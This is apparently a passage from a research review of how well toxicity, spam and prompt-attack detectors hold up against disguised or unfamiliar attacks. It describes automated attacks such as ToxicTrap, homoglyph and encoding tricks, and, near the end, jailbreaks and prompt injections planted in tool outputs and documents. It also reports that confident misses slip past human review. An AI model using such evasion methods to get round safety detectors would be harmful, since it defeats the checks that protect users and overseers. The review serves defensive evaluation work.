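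The joint detector also had nine times as much training data, 23,256 texts against 2,584. Some of its advantage may therefore come from being better at recognising toxicity in general. It would have a further advantage if the same comment can appear with repeated letters in its training data and with swapped letters in a test set. A fairer comparison would train the joint detector on 2,584 texts in total, or about 287 per pattern.

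Belinkov and Bisk (2017) made an older comparison of this kind in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They trained models to translate talks from French, German and Czech into English, with errors added to the foreign text. A program created keyboard typos by replacing one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key. It added natural errors by replacing words with mistakes that people had made, which for French came from Wikipedia edit histories.

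They built two models. The simpler one represents a word as the average of its letters' vectors, so it ignores letter order. The stronger one, charCNN, passes small filters over successive letters. The table gives both models' results for French in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human translation.

| Model | Errors in training text | Clean text | Typos | Natural errors |
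|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter average | none | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| Letter average | typos | 31.88 | 29.75 | 13.16 |
| Letter average | natural errors | 26.94 | 5.30 | 27.49 |
| charCNN | none | 42.54 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| charCNN | typos | 38.49 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| charCNN | natural errors | 28.77 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| charCNN | mixture of three types | 36.97 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

In the table, training on one type of error improved scores on the other little, if at all, compared with training on clean text. The simpler model's score on natural errors rose from 12.58 to 13.16 after training on typos, while the stronger model's score fell from 17.42 to 16.86.

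The last row comes from a model trained on a mixture of typos, natural errors and words with all their letters scrambled. Each training sentence was given one type at random, so the model had as many training sentences as the others but saw each type in only about a third of them. It scored 3.6 points less on typos than the model trained on typos alone, and 4.2 points less on natural errors than the model trained on natural errors alone. When training included no examples of the tested type, the shortfall was 32 points on typos and 19 on natural errors. Splitting the same amount of training data between several types therefore lowered scores, but by much less than leaving out the tested type.

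However, varied training data helps only if the model can learn from it. When Belinkov and Bisk trained the letter-averaging model on the same mixture, its French scores dropped to about 3 on every type of error they tested.

The translation results also show one-way transfer. The French charCNN model trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.46 on words with two adjacent letters swapped, while the model trained on swaps scored 2.72 on scrambled words. The cause is fairly clear: a swap is one possible result of a scramble, so training on scrambles includes swaps. This does not explain why training on inserted symbols helps with repeated letters in DynEscape, since neither pattern includes the other.

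Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors from their German data to see why training on artificial errors had helped so little. About a third were phonetic, such as spelling a word as it sounds, and another third were missing letters. Their artificial errors included neither type. This looks like another case of missing coverage. A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), supports that reading, since models trained on a broader mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to natural errors. When each type of artificial error was tried separately on German, deleting letters helped by far the most. In DynEscape, training on removal also gave the highest average on the other eight patterns, though the two experiments have little else in common.

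### Noise in photographs

Training a model on more types of perturbation does not guarantee that it will handle a new type. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on distorted photographs and compared them with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Both chose among 16 categories, such as dog, car and bottle, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

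Networks trained on a single distortion beat the human observers on that distortion by a wide margin. On other distortions, they often did no better than a network trained on ordinary photographs, and sometimes did worse. The most striking failure was between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Networks trained on one had close to chance accuracy on the other, even though the two look much alike to people.

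Geirhos and colleagues then trained a network on every distortion in the set except one of these two types of noise. It reached high accuracy on all eight distortions in its training data, so again they seemed to interfere little with each other. But its accuracy on the omitted noise stayed between 11% and 14%, whereas a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Even training on the other, similar-looking noise had hardly helped. These networks started from random weights, which may make them more dependent on the exact training distortions than a pretrained language model would be.

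In the image experiments, a parallel to the exact 50.00% scores in DynEscape is that a network trained on ordinary photographs labelled almost every picture as a bottle when strong uniform noise was added. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalysed the data of Geirhos and colleagues to see which categories were mistaken for which. People mistook one category for another more often than the reverse in 71% of category pairs, a sign that their errors were spread widely. The figure was 50% for networks trained on one distortion and 58% for those trained on mixtures of noise, although both groups were more accurate than people. Training on noise had reduced the number of errors without spreading them as widely as human errors.

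### Doubts about the size of the gap

DynEscape's figure of 62% on unfamiliar patterns has no proper baseline, because Kang and colleagues did not test a BERT model fine-tuned the same way on plain comments. The closest substitute in their results is Detoxify, an open-source detector that its developers fine-tuned on ordinary Jigsaw comments. Its original version averages 60% on the seven patterns that alter words, compared with 66% for detectors trained on a different one of the seven. On the two prefixes, it averages 74%, compared with 50% for the detectors trained on altered words. Training on one altered-word pattern may therefore have slightly improved performance on the others but made it much worse on prefixes.

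The harm may have arisen because each specialised detector was fine-tuned on 2,584 perturbed texts and no plain ones, whereas Detoxify had been trained on many plainly spelled insults. A moderation team would normally add disguised examples to its existing data, as in ordinary adversarial training, so its detector would be less likely to lose the ability to recognise plain insults. Kang and colleagues do not report the fine-tuned detectors' accuracy on clean text, which would have helped to test this explanation.

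Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about current detectors. All the fine-tuned detectors use the same version of BERT, a model from 2018, and each result comes from a single training run. The texts had all already fooled a detector, and *ContiGuard* calls their perturbations extreme compared with those in a collection that people had written themselves. The test sets also differed in difficulty before perturbation, when Detoxify correctly labelled 95% of the comments in the homoglyph set but only 87% of those in the removal set. None of this would create a gap as large as the one between 83.93% and 50.00%, but it makes it hard to generalise from the exact size of the average gap.

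A larger experiment on toxic comments found more carry-over from one perturbation to others. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) tested RoBERTa on ten types of character edit, applied to randomly chosen words instead of the most incriminating ones. The three tasks were labelling toxic comments from Jigsaw, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and marking each word's part of speech. The table shows the average improvement over a model without adversarial training, in percentage points relative to its score on clean text.

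| Training data | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack used in the test | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| All the other attacks | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| One other attack | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Training on a single attack other than the one tested gave more than half the benefit of training on the tested attack for toxic-comment detection, but almost none for part-of-speech tagging. A detector may need only one of the several clues that a toxic comment often contains, while part-of-speech tagging requires a label for every word. That would explain the difference between the tasks, but it makes the contrast with DynEscape more puzzling, since DynEscape and the toxic-comment experiment both use comments from Jigsaw.

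The choice of measure may explain part of it. For toxic comments, Eger and Benz used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an unfamiliar disguise lowers the scores to 0.3 for harmful texts and 0.1 for harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector would label all of them harmless and have an accuracy of 50%, but the area under the curve would be 100%. Some of the exact 50.00% scores in DynEscape could come from detectors of this kind. A new threshold would fix them, though a team would need some labelled examples of the new disguise to choose it. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, which was about 560,000 comments for Eger and Benz.

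Eger and Benz published results for every pair of attacks only for part-of-speech tagging. Training on most attacks that removed or replaced characters helped against others of that kind. The two attacks that shuffled letters formed a separate group, and phonetic spelling formed another. One-way transfer appeared here too. At the highest attack strength, training on natural typing errors raised the score under inserted symbols by 29.56 points, but training on inserted symbols raised the score under natural errors by only 2.33. Unusually, training on almost any other attack helped against replacing letters with visually similar characters.

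Recent work has not settled how far the gap extends beyond BERT. In *ContiGuard*, Kang and colleagues repeated the cross-pattern test with a slightly larger classifier on top of BERT and again found good results on the trained pattern and near-random ones on many others. A one-off training failure is therefore less likely to explain the gap, but the dataset and language model were the same. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tests large language models and finds that two forms of training on noisy text each cut sensitivity to character noise from 0.30 to 0.17 (lower is more robust). Sensitivity to word noise barely changed, but it was already low, so this is weak evidence against carry-over. For spam filters, Salman and colleagues call the benefit of adversarial training "class-bounded" because it carried over well to other edits of Latin letters but much less to homoglyphs.

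## Experiments in which training carries over to unseen attacks

Salman and colleagues based the phrase "class-bounded" on an experiment with spam text messages. Their BERT filter did almost as well against five attacks when trained on only two others as when trained on every attack. Kang and colleagues' repetition detector did no better than guessing on any pattern it hadn't been trained on. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments left very different amounts of room for improvement.

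### A spam filter trained on two attacks

The filter is a small version of BERT that Salman and colleagues trained on about 57,000 messages, both spam and legitimate. It caught 910 of 913 phishing messages from a separate collection published in 2024. The researchers then disguised spam in nine ways. Five attacks edit the letters of a word by adding a space, inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. A sixth replaces a whole word with one of similar meaning. The other three exploit character encoding, using invisible characters, homoglyphs from other scripts, or control characters that change the order in which a phone displays the text.

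The letter edits changed at most one character in a word, and only in words from a list of the 500 most common spam keywords. The edits left web addresses and phone numbers unchanged, so the filter still had plenty of evidence for identifying spam.

For the test of carry-over, Salman and colleagues took 10% of the spam in the training set, or about 2,100 messages, and attacked it with inserted letters and invisible characters. They added the results to the full set of unperturbed messages and trained BERT again with the same settings, holding out the other seven attacks. Another copy of BERT trained on all nine attacks gives the standard of comparison. If a is the percentage of attacked spam that a filter catches, the share of the available gain that carries over is

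C = (a_two − a_before) / (a_all − a_before).

C is 0% if training on the two attacks did not help the detector on a held-out attack, and 100% if it helped as much as training on all nine.

| Held-out attack | Before (%) | Trained on two attacks (%) | Trained on all nine (%) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 50% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 94% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 92% |
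| Similar symbols | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 111% |
| Replaced words | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 118% |
| Changed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 66% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 66% |

Salman and colleagues put the first five attacks in the same class as inserted letters, and the last two, changed display order and homoglyphs, in a different class. Comparing the third column with the fourth, they find a shortfall of at most 2.3 points for the first five attacks, 4.0 for changed display order and 19.8 for homoglyphs, so they call the transfer class-bounded.

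But the ordinary filter already caught 94% to 97% of the first five. If training on two attacks had achieved nothing, the shortfall on these would still have been only 1.7 to 4.6 points, so a small shortfall is weak evidence of transfer. Measured by C, homoglyphs did better than added spaces, even though added spaces are supposed to belong to the trained class. Deleted and swapped letters did better than either, so there may well be some advantage for similar attacks, but the figures for them rest on very few messages. Salman and colleagues say the attacked test set had 300 messages. Some of their percentages, such as 96.94%, are impossible with 300 messages but would fit 392. With either size, the 2.3-point gap between the two filters on added spaces is fewer than ten messages.

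The grouping is also debatable. It puts replacing a word with a synonym in the same class as inserting a letter, though the mechanisms are hardly the same. The other class contains only two attacks, and one of them, changed display order, did not survive sending when the researchers tried it on real phones. The case for a boundary between the classes therefore depends on homoglyphs. A filter that misses a fifth of homoglyph spam is worse than one that misses hardly any, but much better than one that misses 59%.

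Some of the improvement may have come from the added examples all being spam, which could have made the filter more likely to call any message spam. Its score on plain spam also rose, from 99.0% to 99.7%. Retraining it with extra copies of plain spam would have shown how much of the gain came from adding spam alone. The attacked test messages were all spam too, so the experiment can't show whether the filter learned to recognize disguised words or to treat strange characters as a sign of spam.

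The comparison filter's score is also in doubt, because Salman and colleagues describe its training data inconsistently. In one passage they write that the attacked examples for training on all nine attacks came from the training set, and in another that they came from the test set, which also supplied the messages for the attack tests. If the second is right, the filter may have been trained on some of its test messages, which would make both its 99.5% on homoglyphs and the 19.8-point gap too high. The filter trained on two attacks does not have this problem, because its examples came only from the training set.

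### Voting, and a check on the homoglyph result

An attack that confuses one tokenizer may not affect another, so Salman and colleagues also combined detectors that process text differently. One ensemble combines the BERT filter trained on two attacks with fastText, a simple classifier based on pieces of words, and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word. They tried three voting rules, which labeled a message spam if any member did, if at least two did, or only if all three did.

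On homoglyphs, the any-vote rule caught 88.6% of the spam, the two-vote rule 48.6% and the unanimous rule 20.6%. One passage in the paper gives 91.42% for the any-vote rule, but the table and another passage both give 88.6%, so 91.42% looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

The members' own scores offer an independent check. Let r_1, r_2 and r_3 be the shares of attacked spam that the three members catch, and v the number of members that vote "spam" on a message. Then

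P(v ≥ 1) + P(v ≥ 2) + P(v = 3) = r_1 + r_2 + r_3.

For example, a message with two spam votes counts twice on the left, because it passes the any-vote and two-vote rules, and twice on the right, because it is a success for two members.

An earlier ensemble, which used the ordinary BERT filter instead of the retrained one, passes this check. Its homoglyph scores under the three rules add up to 147.2, and its members' scores add up to 33.4 + 72.4 + 41.3 = 147.1. The totals match equally closely for plain spam and for all the other attacks. In the new ensemble, only the BERT score changes, from 41.3 to 79.7, so the members' scores add up to 185.5, but the scores under the three rules add up to only 157.8, or 160.6 if the 91.42% figure is used.

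Neither version of the any-vote score is consistent with the other figures. If the table of votes is correct and fastText and the LSTM performed as before, the retrained BERT filter caught only about 52% of the homoglyph spam. C would then fall from 66% to 18%, and "class-bounded" would be a fair description after all. The two sides differ by nearly 28 points on homoglyphs but by at most 3.7 points on plain spam and the other attacks, so rounding or a small change in the test set is unlikely to explain the homoglyph mismatch. The 79.7% figure is the study's main evidence that training carries over to a different kind of encoding attack, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

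Under the any-vote rule, the ensemble also wrongly flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, about ten times as many as the ordinary BERT filter. If 5% of incoming messages were spam, only 64% of the messages it flagged would actually be spam. Most of these false alarms probably come from the LSTM, which has a false positive rate of 2.90% by itself. The LSTM also caught 72.4% of homoglyph spam without any adversarial training. It replaces every word outside a list of 14,000 with the same unknown-word token, and it may have learned to associate that token with spam. That would help it catch homoglyphs but also make it more likely to flag legitimate messages with unusual words.

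Larger ensembles seem to produce even more false positives. Salman and colleagues report a false positive rate of 11.36% when they apply the any-vote rule to all seven detectors they trained themselves. This figure is also doubtful, because an any-vote ensemble can't raise more false alarms than its members do in total, and the seven detectors' individual rates add up to only 6.38%.

Salman and colleagues recommend requiring a majority or unanimous vote for one-time passcodes and bank messages, where a false alarm does the most harm. Under these rules, however, the new ensemble misses more than half of the homoglyph spam. The single BERT filter trained on all nine attacks catches 99.5% of it, with a false positive rate of 0.82%. The ensemble's false positive rate under the stricter rules is probably lower. Salman and colleagues don't report it, but they say that such rules often bring the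 rate close to zero. Voting may still be useful against an attack missing from the training data, although the ensemble is still limited by what its members can detect.

### A stronger attacker

The spam experiment used the same attacked messages for every filter, whereas a determined user would keep changing the text until it got through. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, automated this kind of attack with a program called ToxicTrap. It first ranks the words in a toxic text by how much the detector's prediction depends on each. It then works down the list, trying letter edits, homoglyphs and synonyms until the detector labels the text harmless or the permitted changes run out. It discards any change that shifts the sentence's meaning too far, as measured by a language model, or that replaces a word with a different part of speech,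 such as a verb with a noun.

In one example, ToxicTrap replaced "idiot" in "The village idiot" with another insult, and the detector's toxicity score fell from 92.8% to less than 0.1%. After adversarial training, the altered phrase scored 86.8%.

Bespalov and colleagues tested whether training carries over to unseen attacks, using a BERT model that classifies tweets as hateful, merely offensive or neither. They trained one copy against ToxicTrap and another on tweets altered by five older attacks. Three of the older attacks substitute synonyms, one edits letters and one does both. They then ran a new ToxicTrap attack on each copy.

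| Training | ToxicTrap's success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets only | 72.2% |
| Ordinary tweets and ToxicTrap | 11.2% |
| Ordinary tweets and five older attacks | 6.1% |

The detector trained without ToxicTrap examples withstood the attack better than the one trained with them. Successful attacks also had to change more words, 33% on average, up from 19%. Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which version of the search produced the 11.2% figure.

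This is stronger evidence of robustness than a score on a fixed test set, because the attacker adapted to the defence, but it is weaker evidence of transfer to new attacks. One of the five older attacks makes almost the same edits as ToxicTrap: it inserts, deletes and swaps letters, substitutes look-alikes and replaces words with synonyms, though it chooses from the five nearest synonyms and ToxicTrap from the nearest 20. The detector's training data therefore included nearly every type of edit, and the main difference was how ToxicTrap selects and combines them. The detector was also trained on more attacked tweets than the copy trained on ToxicTrap alone, which may explain why it performed better.

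The gain came with worse performance on ordinary tweets. Average recall across the three classes fell from 0.71 to 0.64 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.69, while the area under the ROC curve barely changed (0.935 to 0.932). The detector still ranked tweets about as well as before but sorted them into classes less accurately. If the new errors came from labelling more tweets offensive, they would also have made ToxicTrap attacks harder, since an attack succeeds only when the detector labels a tweet harmless. About 82% of the test tweets are offensive or hateful, and no attack could succeed against a detector that labelled every tweet offensive. Bespalov and colleagues report no false positive rate that would show whether the detector was labelling more tweets offensive.

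The result for tweets may not hold elsewhere. On Jigsaw's comments, ToxicTrap succeeded against an ordinary binary detector 99% of the time, and still succeeded 60% of the time after the detector was trained on ToxicTrap itself. For a detector that assigns several labels to a comment, the rate fell from 99% to 72%. The five-attack training was tried only on tweets, but on these comments, training on other attacks probably would not have protected a detector from ToxicTrap much better than training on ToxicTrap did.

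### New mixtures of familiar rules

Real users can also combine disguises. In *KOTOX*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a Korean dataset of such combinations. They wrote 17 rules for disguising text, grouped by whether they exploit the sound of Korean, the look of its letters, other scripts, spacing and syllable order, or added symbols and emojis. Three annotators selected 2,294 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral. A program then disguised each pair three times, using two, three and then four rules. It applied the same rules to both sentences in a pair, so the presence of a disguise gave no clue to the label.

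The researchers fine-tuned three existing toxicity detectors on the plain pairs, the disguised pairs or both. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores on disguised test sentences.

| Detector | No Korean fine-tuning | Plain pairs | Disguised pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 36.3 | 65.9 | 71.7 | 71.3 |
| offensiveRoBERTa | 33.6 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| toxicity-xlmr-v2 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 89.6 | 88.1 |

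Fine-tuning on plain sentences improved HateBERT by about 30 points and offensiveRoBERTa by about 36 on disguises they had never seen. These improvements were 84% and 71% of the available gain as measured by C, with training on disguised pairs as the standard. The third detector's F1 score rose from 79 to 95 on plain sentences, but it got slightly worse on disguised ones. The difference is probably due to where the detectors started. Before fine-tuning, HateBERT and offensiveRoBERTa could barely classify even plain Korean, with F1 scores of 37 and 33, so most of their improvement came from learning to do the task at all. A large value of C can therefore reflect a poor starting point rather than robustness to new attacks.

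All 17 rules appear in the training data, so the disguised test sentences don't test the detectors on an unseen rule. Some of the mixtures should be new, however, because 17 rules can form 2,380 different sets of four and only 1,835 training pairs have four rules. Detectors that learned each mixture separately would presumably have done poorly on many of the test sentences. The program used some rules much more often than others, which reduces the number of new mixtures by an unknown amount.

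How often a rule appears in the training data may matter more than how it disguises text. After training on the disguised data, HateBERT misclassified 27% of the sentences with sound-based rules, compared with 35% for rules that change spacing or syllable order and 36% for rules that add symbols. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that some disguises are harder than others, but sound-based rules also make up a large part of the dataset, so the detector trained on more examples of them.

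Lee and colleagues also tested disguises written by people, using 144 reviews they collected from Agoda, Google Maps and similar sites. They asked language models to restore the plain Korean and scored the results by chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Artificial disguises, before and after fine-tuning | Real reviews, before and after fine-tuning | Gain on reviews as a share of gain on artificial disguises |
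|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 → 36.3 | 11.4 → 22.0 | 51% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 → 34.4 | 5.8 → 29.4 | 88% |
| Bllossom | 14.1 → 40.0 | 15.8 → 30.6 | 57% |

Between half and nine-tenths of the improvement therefore carried over from disguises generated by the program to real ones. The 2019 follow-up to Belinkov and Bisk's work also found that training on a broad mixture of artificial errors helped translation models handle natural ones. Variety in the training data seems to help in both settings, and Lee and colleagues also had the advantage of modelling their rules on real examples.

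The Korean models only restored text, though, so a detector would still have to judge the result. The choice of starting model also mattered at least as much as the fine-tuning. With no fine-tuning and no examples, GPT-4.1 scored 41.8 on the artificial disguises, above all three fine-tuned models, and five examples in the prompt raised its score to 52.6. Native speakers scored 82.1 on a sample of 500 sentences, well above any of these models.

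### Why these results differ from near-chance transfer

The measure C makes the studies easier to compare. Among the seven patterns that alter words, Kang and colleagues' detectors averaged 83% on the pattern they were trained on and 66% on the others. If Detoxify's 60% is a fair baseline, about a quarter of the available gain carried over. Training on one other attack improved Eger and Benz's toxic-comment detector by 7 points, and training on the tested attack improved it by 12, so C is 58%. For the homoglyphs in the spam experiment, C is either 66% or 18%, depending on which of the figures is wrong. These estimates are rough, but they are much closer together than the descriptions "no better than guessing" and "almost perfect".

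Much of the apparent conflict comes from how strong each detector was before any training on attacks. Salman and colleagues' filter was very unlikely to fail on lightly misspelled spam, because a message with its web address and phone number intact still looks like spam when one letter of "prize" is wrong. In a short insult, the disguised word may be the only evidence. DynEscape's program also disguised the words that contributed most to a toxic verdict, which removed more of what a detector relies on.

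Whether training carries over also depends on how similar the attacks are, but researchers' labels are a poor guide to similarity. ToxicTrap was labelled unseen, although it shared nearly all its edits with an attack in the training set. Repeated and swapped letters are classed as one family, yet training on repeated letters did not help Kang and colleagues' detector with swapped ones. Homoglyphs are the best test of a new mechanism in these experiments, but the published figures for them contradict each other.

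A detector's score depends heavily on how the test texts were selected. If 1,000 spam messages each had a deleted letter, the ordinary filter in the spam experiment would catch about 952. Its accuracy would be zero if a researcher tested it only on the 48 it missed, much as DynEscape's program kept only texts that had fooled a detector. The filter trained on two attacks would miss about 15 of the 1,000. If all 15 were among the 48, its accuracy would be 69% on the 48, compared with 98.5% on the full thousand. The filter trained on all nine attacks would score about 73% on the 48. Selection therefore lowers every score without necessarily changing how much of the gain carries over. It also can't explain the widest gaps in DynEscape, because the program selected texts for every pattern in the same way.

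Those gaps more likely arose because Kang and colleagues fine-tuned each detector on one kind of disguise and no plain text, whereas Salman and colleagues and Bespalov and colleagues added attacked texts to the full set of ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues' Korean results complicate this explanation, because their best detector scored 96.3 on plain sentences after training on disguised ones alone and 96.2 after training on both. But the disguised sentences mixed 17 rules, so the detector would have gained little from learning features peculiar to one rule, and this variety may have had the same effect as adding plain text. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could fine-tune three detectors on equal numbers of texts, one with repeated letters alone, one with repeated letters and plain comments, and one with repeated letters and several other disguises. The researcher could then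 test all three on swapped letters.

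## Audits of prompt-attack detectors on data they were not trained on

Companies that run chatbots also use detectors. Some check a user's prompt before the language model receives it, and others check the model's reply before the user sees it (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). The attacks here are jailbreaks and prompt injections rather than disguised insults. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model produce something it would normally refuse to write. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

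Developers train these detectors on collections of known attacks and harmless prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark of 18 defences, found that performance varied considerably with the style of jailbreak, and that some defences could not handle new attacks because their developers had used too narrow a range of examples.

But a collection also has its own style. If all the attacks come from a password-guessing game and all the harmless texts from an archive of office emails, a detector can separate them by learning what an office email looks like. This is the same kind of shortcut as treating repeated letters as a sign of harm, but it is harder to notice because nobody put it there deliberately.

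### Leaving out a whole dataset

The usual check is five-fold cross-validation. The developer mixes all the datasets, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test set. The test prompts are new, but the detector has seen others from the same collections. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage:

1. Set aside one dataset.
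2. Train a detector on all the others.
3. Record its scores on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat with a fresh detector for each of the other datasets.
5. Pool the recorded scores and compare the result with cross-validation.

Salman and colleagues' spam experiment held out types of attack. This procedure holds out a source, along with its topics, formatting and labelling habits.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this kind of audit to 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the detectors that do worse in the main comparison are Fomin's own. Each of these detectors takes the vector that a language model computes at the end of the user's message and turns it into a score with a single linear layer, leaving the language model unchanged.

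The measure is AUC (area under the ROC curve), which Eger and Benz also used. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
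| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama, the detector ranks about one pair in 250 wrongly under cross-validation and one in 11 when the dataset is new to it.

Pooling may account for some of the gap. Suppose one detector scores its attacks 0.4 and its harmless prompts 0.2, while another scores them 0.9 and 0.6. Each ranks its own test set perfectly, but in the pool the second detector's harmless prompts score higher than the first one's attacks. Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between left-out datasets. A company with one fixed threshold would have this problem too, but moving a threshold is much easier than training a detector to recognise an attack. Pooling was hard to avoid, because 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, and AUC can't be calculated without both.

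Accuracy varied by dataset. On the six with official test sets, the Llama detector lost between 1.2 and 25.4 points when the dataset was left out of its training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of direct harmful requests, but the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. The choice of language model could matter even more. On InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, the detector caught 98.9% with Llama and none with the smaller Qwen model.

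### Looking for dataset shortcuts

To find out what the detectors had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a detector on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention of feature j is

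r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j,

where w_j is the feature's weight in the full detector and w_j^(−i) its weight without dataset i. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, retention is 0.03, and the feature owed nearly all its influence to that dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama (28%) and 22 with Gemma (44%). The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

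Six of the 14 features would have passed a simpler check because they were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts. A separate classifier using these features correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector could easily rely on the source.

However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accounted for more of the flagged features than any other dataset. A feature that detected such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap even if it were a good sign of an attack. But the feature could equally be a shortcut, because Fomin gave every Mosscap prompt the same introductory instructions.

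Removing the 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies did little better, with the best adding 0.7 points of accuracy. One remedy, which erased the directions in the vectors that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy on one set of injections by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4 points. This suggests that information about the source partly overlaps with information about attacks.

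### When the training data resemble the test

Unlike Fomin, a company choosing a released detector usually can't control its training data, and may not know whether the developer trained it on the benchmark used to advertise it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors and searched the published training data of two of them for copies of the test material.

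The tests cover agents, language models that use tools such as email and calendars. Liu ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to collect harmless outputs, then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. Liu counted any output that changed as an attack. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and code. Liu set each threshold so that 1% of the harmless texts in the test raised a false alarm.

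| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

Across all fifteen detectors, rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01.

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. It contained no attacks from the test half, which was used to calculate the 95.1%. Adding the training half back raised the figure only to 97.9%, so memorised attacks contributed little, but PIGuard had still been trained on similar attacks in similar documents.

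Liu also tested whether training on an attack helps a detector catch it in a different setting. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other attacks. Because there were only nine other attacks, the test could have missed a modest benefit from training on the same attacks. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no test material in its training data. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

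Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The results for both audited detectors fit this conclusion, but two detectors are a small sample, and similarity of form doesn't explain why PIGuard did so much better on τ-bench than on AgentDojo when neither resembled its training data. False alarms explain some of the difference. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When the threshold was raised enough to cut false alarms to 1%, PIGuard missed almost every attack.

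### Confident misses

A company has to choose a detector's threshold before new attacks arrive. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, simulated this with three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and kept it fixed for the others. The detectors missed between 1% and 14% of the attacks in a jailbreak collection. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the attacks that used instructions hidden in documents to change the model's task but contained nothing harmful.

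The thresholds were already poor on the original dataset, where the detectors missed 53% to 84% of the attacks. So the experiment shows large differences between datasets more than a steady decline in performance as the data becomes less familiar.

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. If p is the estimated probability of an attack, the average of 1 − p over the misses was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case. Biswas acknowledges that much of this follows from the thresholds, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so no detector's average could have been lower than 0.972. The miss rates are better evidence. The larger Prompt Guard model scored 69% of the hidden instructions below about 0.004, so a company that sent only borderline scores to human reviewers would never have reviewed those instructions.

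This may not show up in an ordinary calibration check. Calibration error measures how far a detector's scores are from the actual frequency of attacks. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are attacks. For hidden instructions with harmful content, the same Prompt Guard model had a calibration error of 0.062 over all texts and 0.907 over the attacks alone. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every text zero would have had an overall error of only 0.072.

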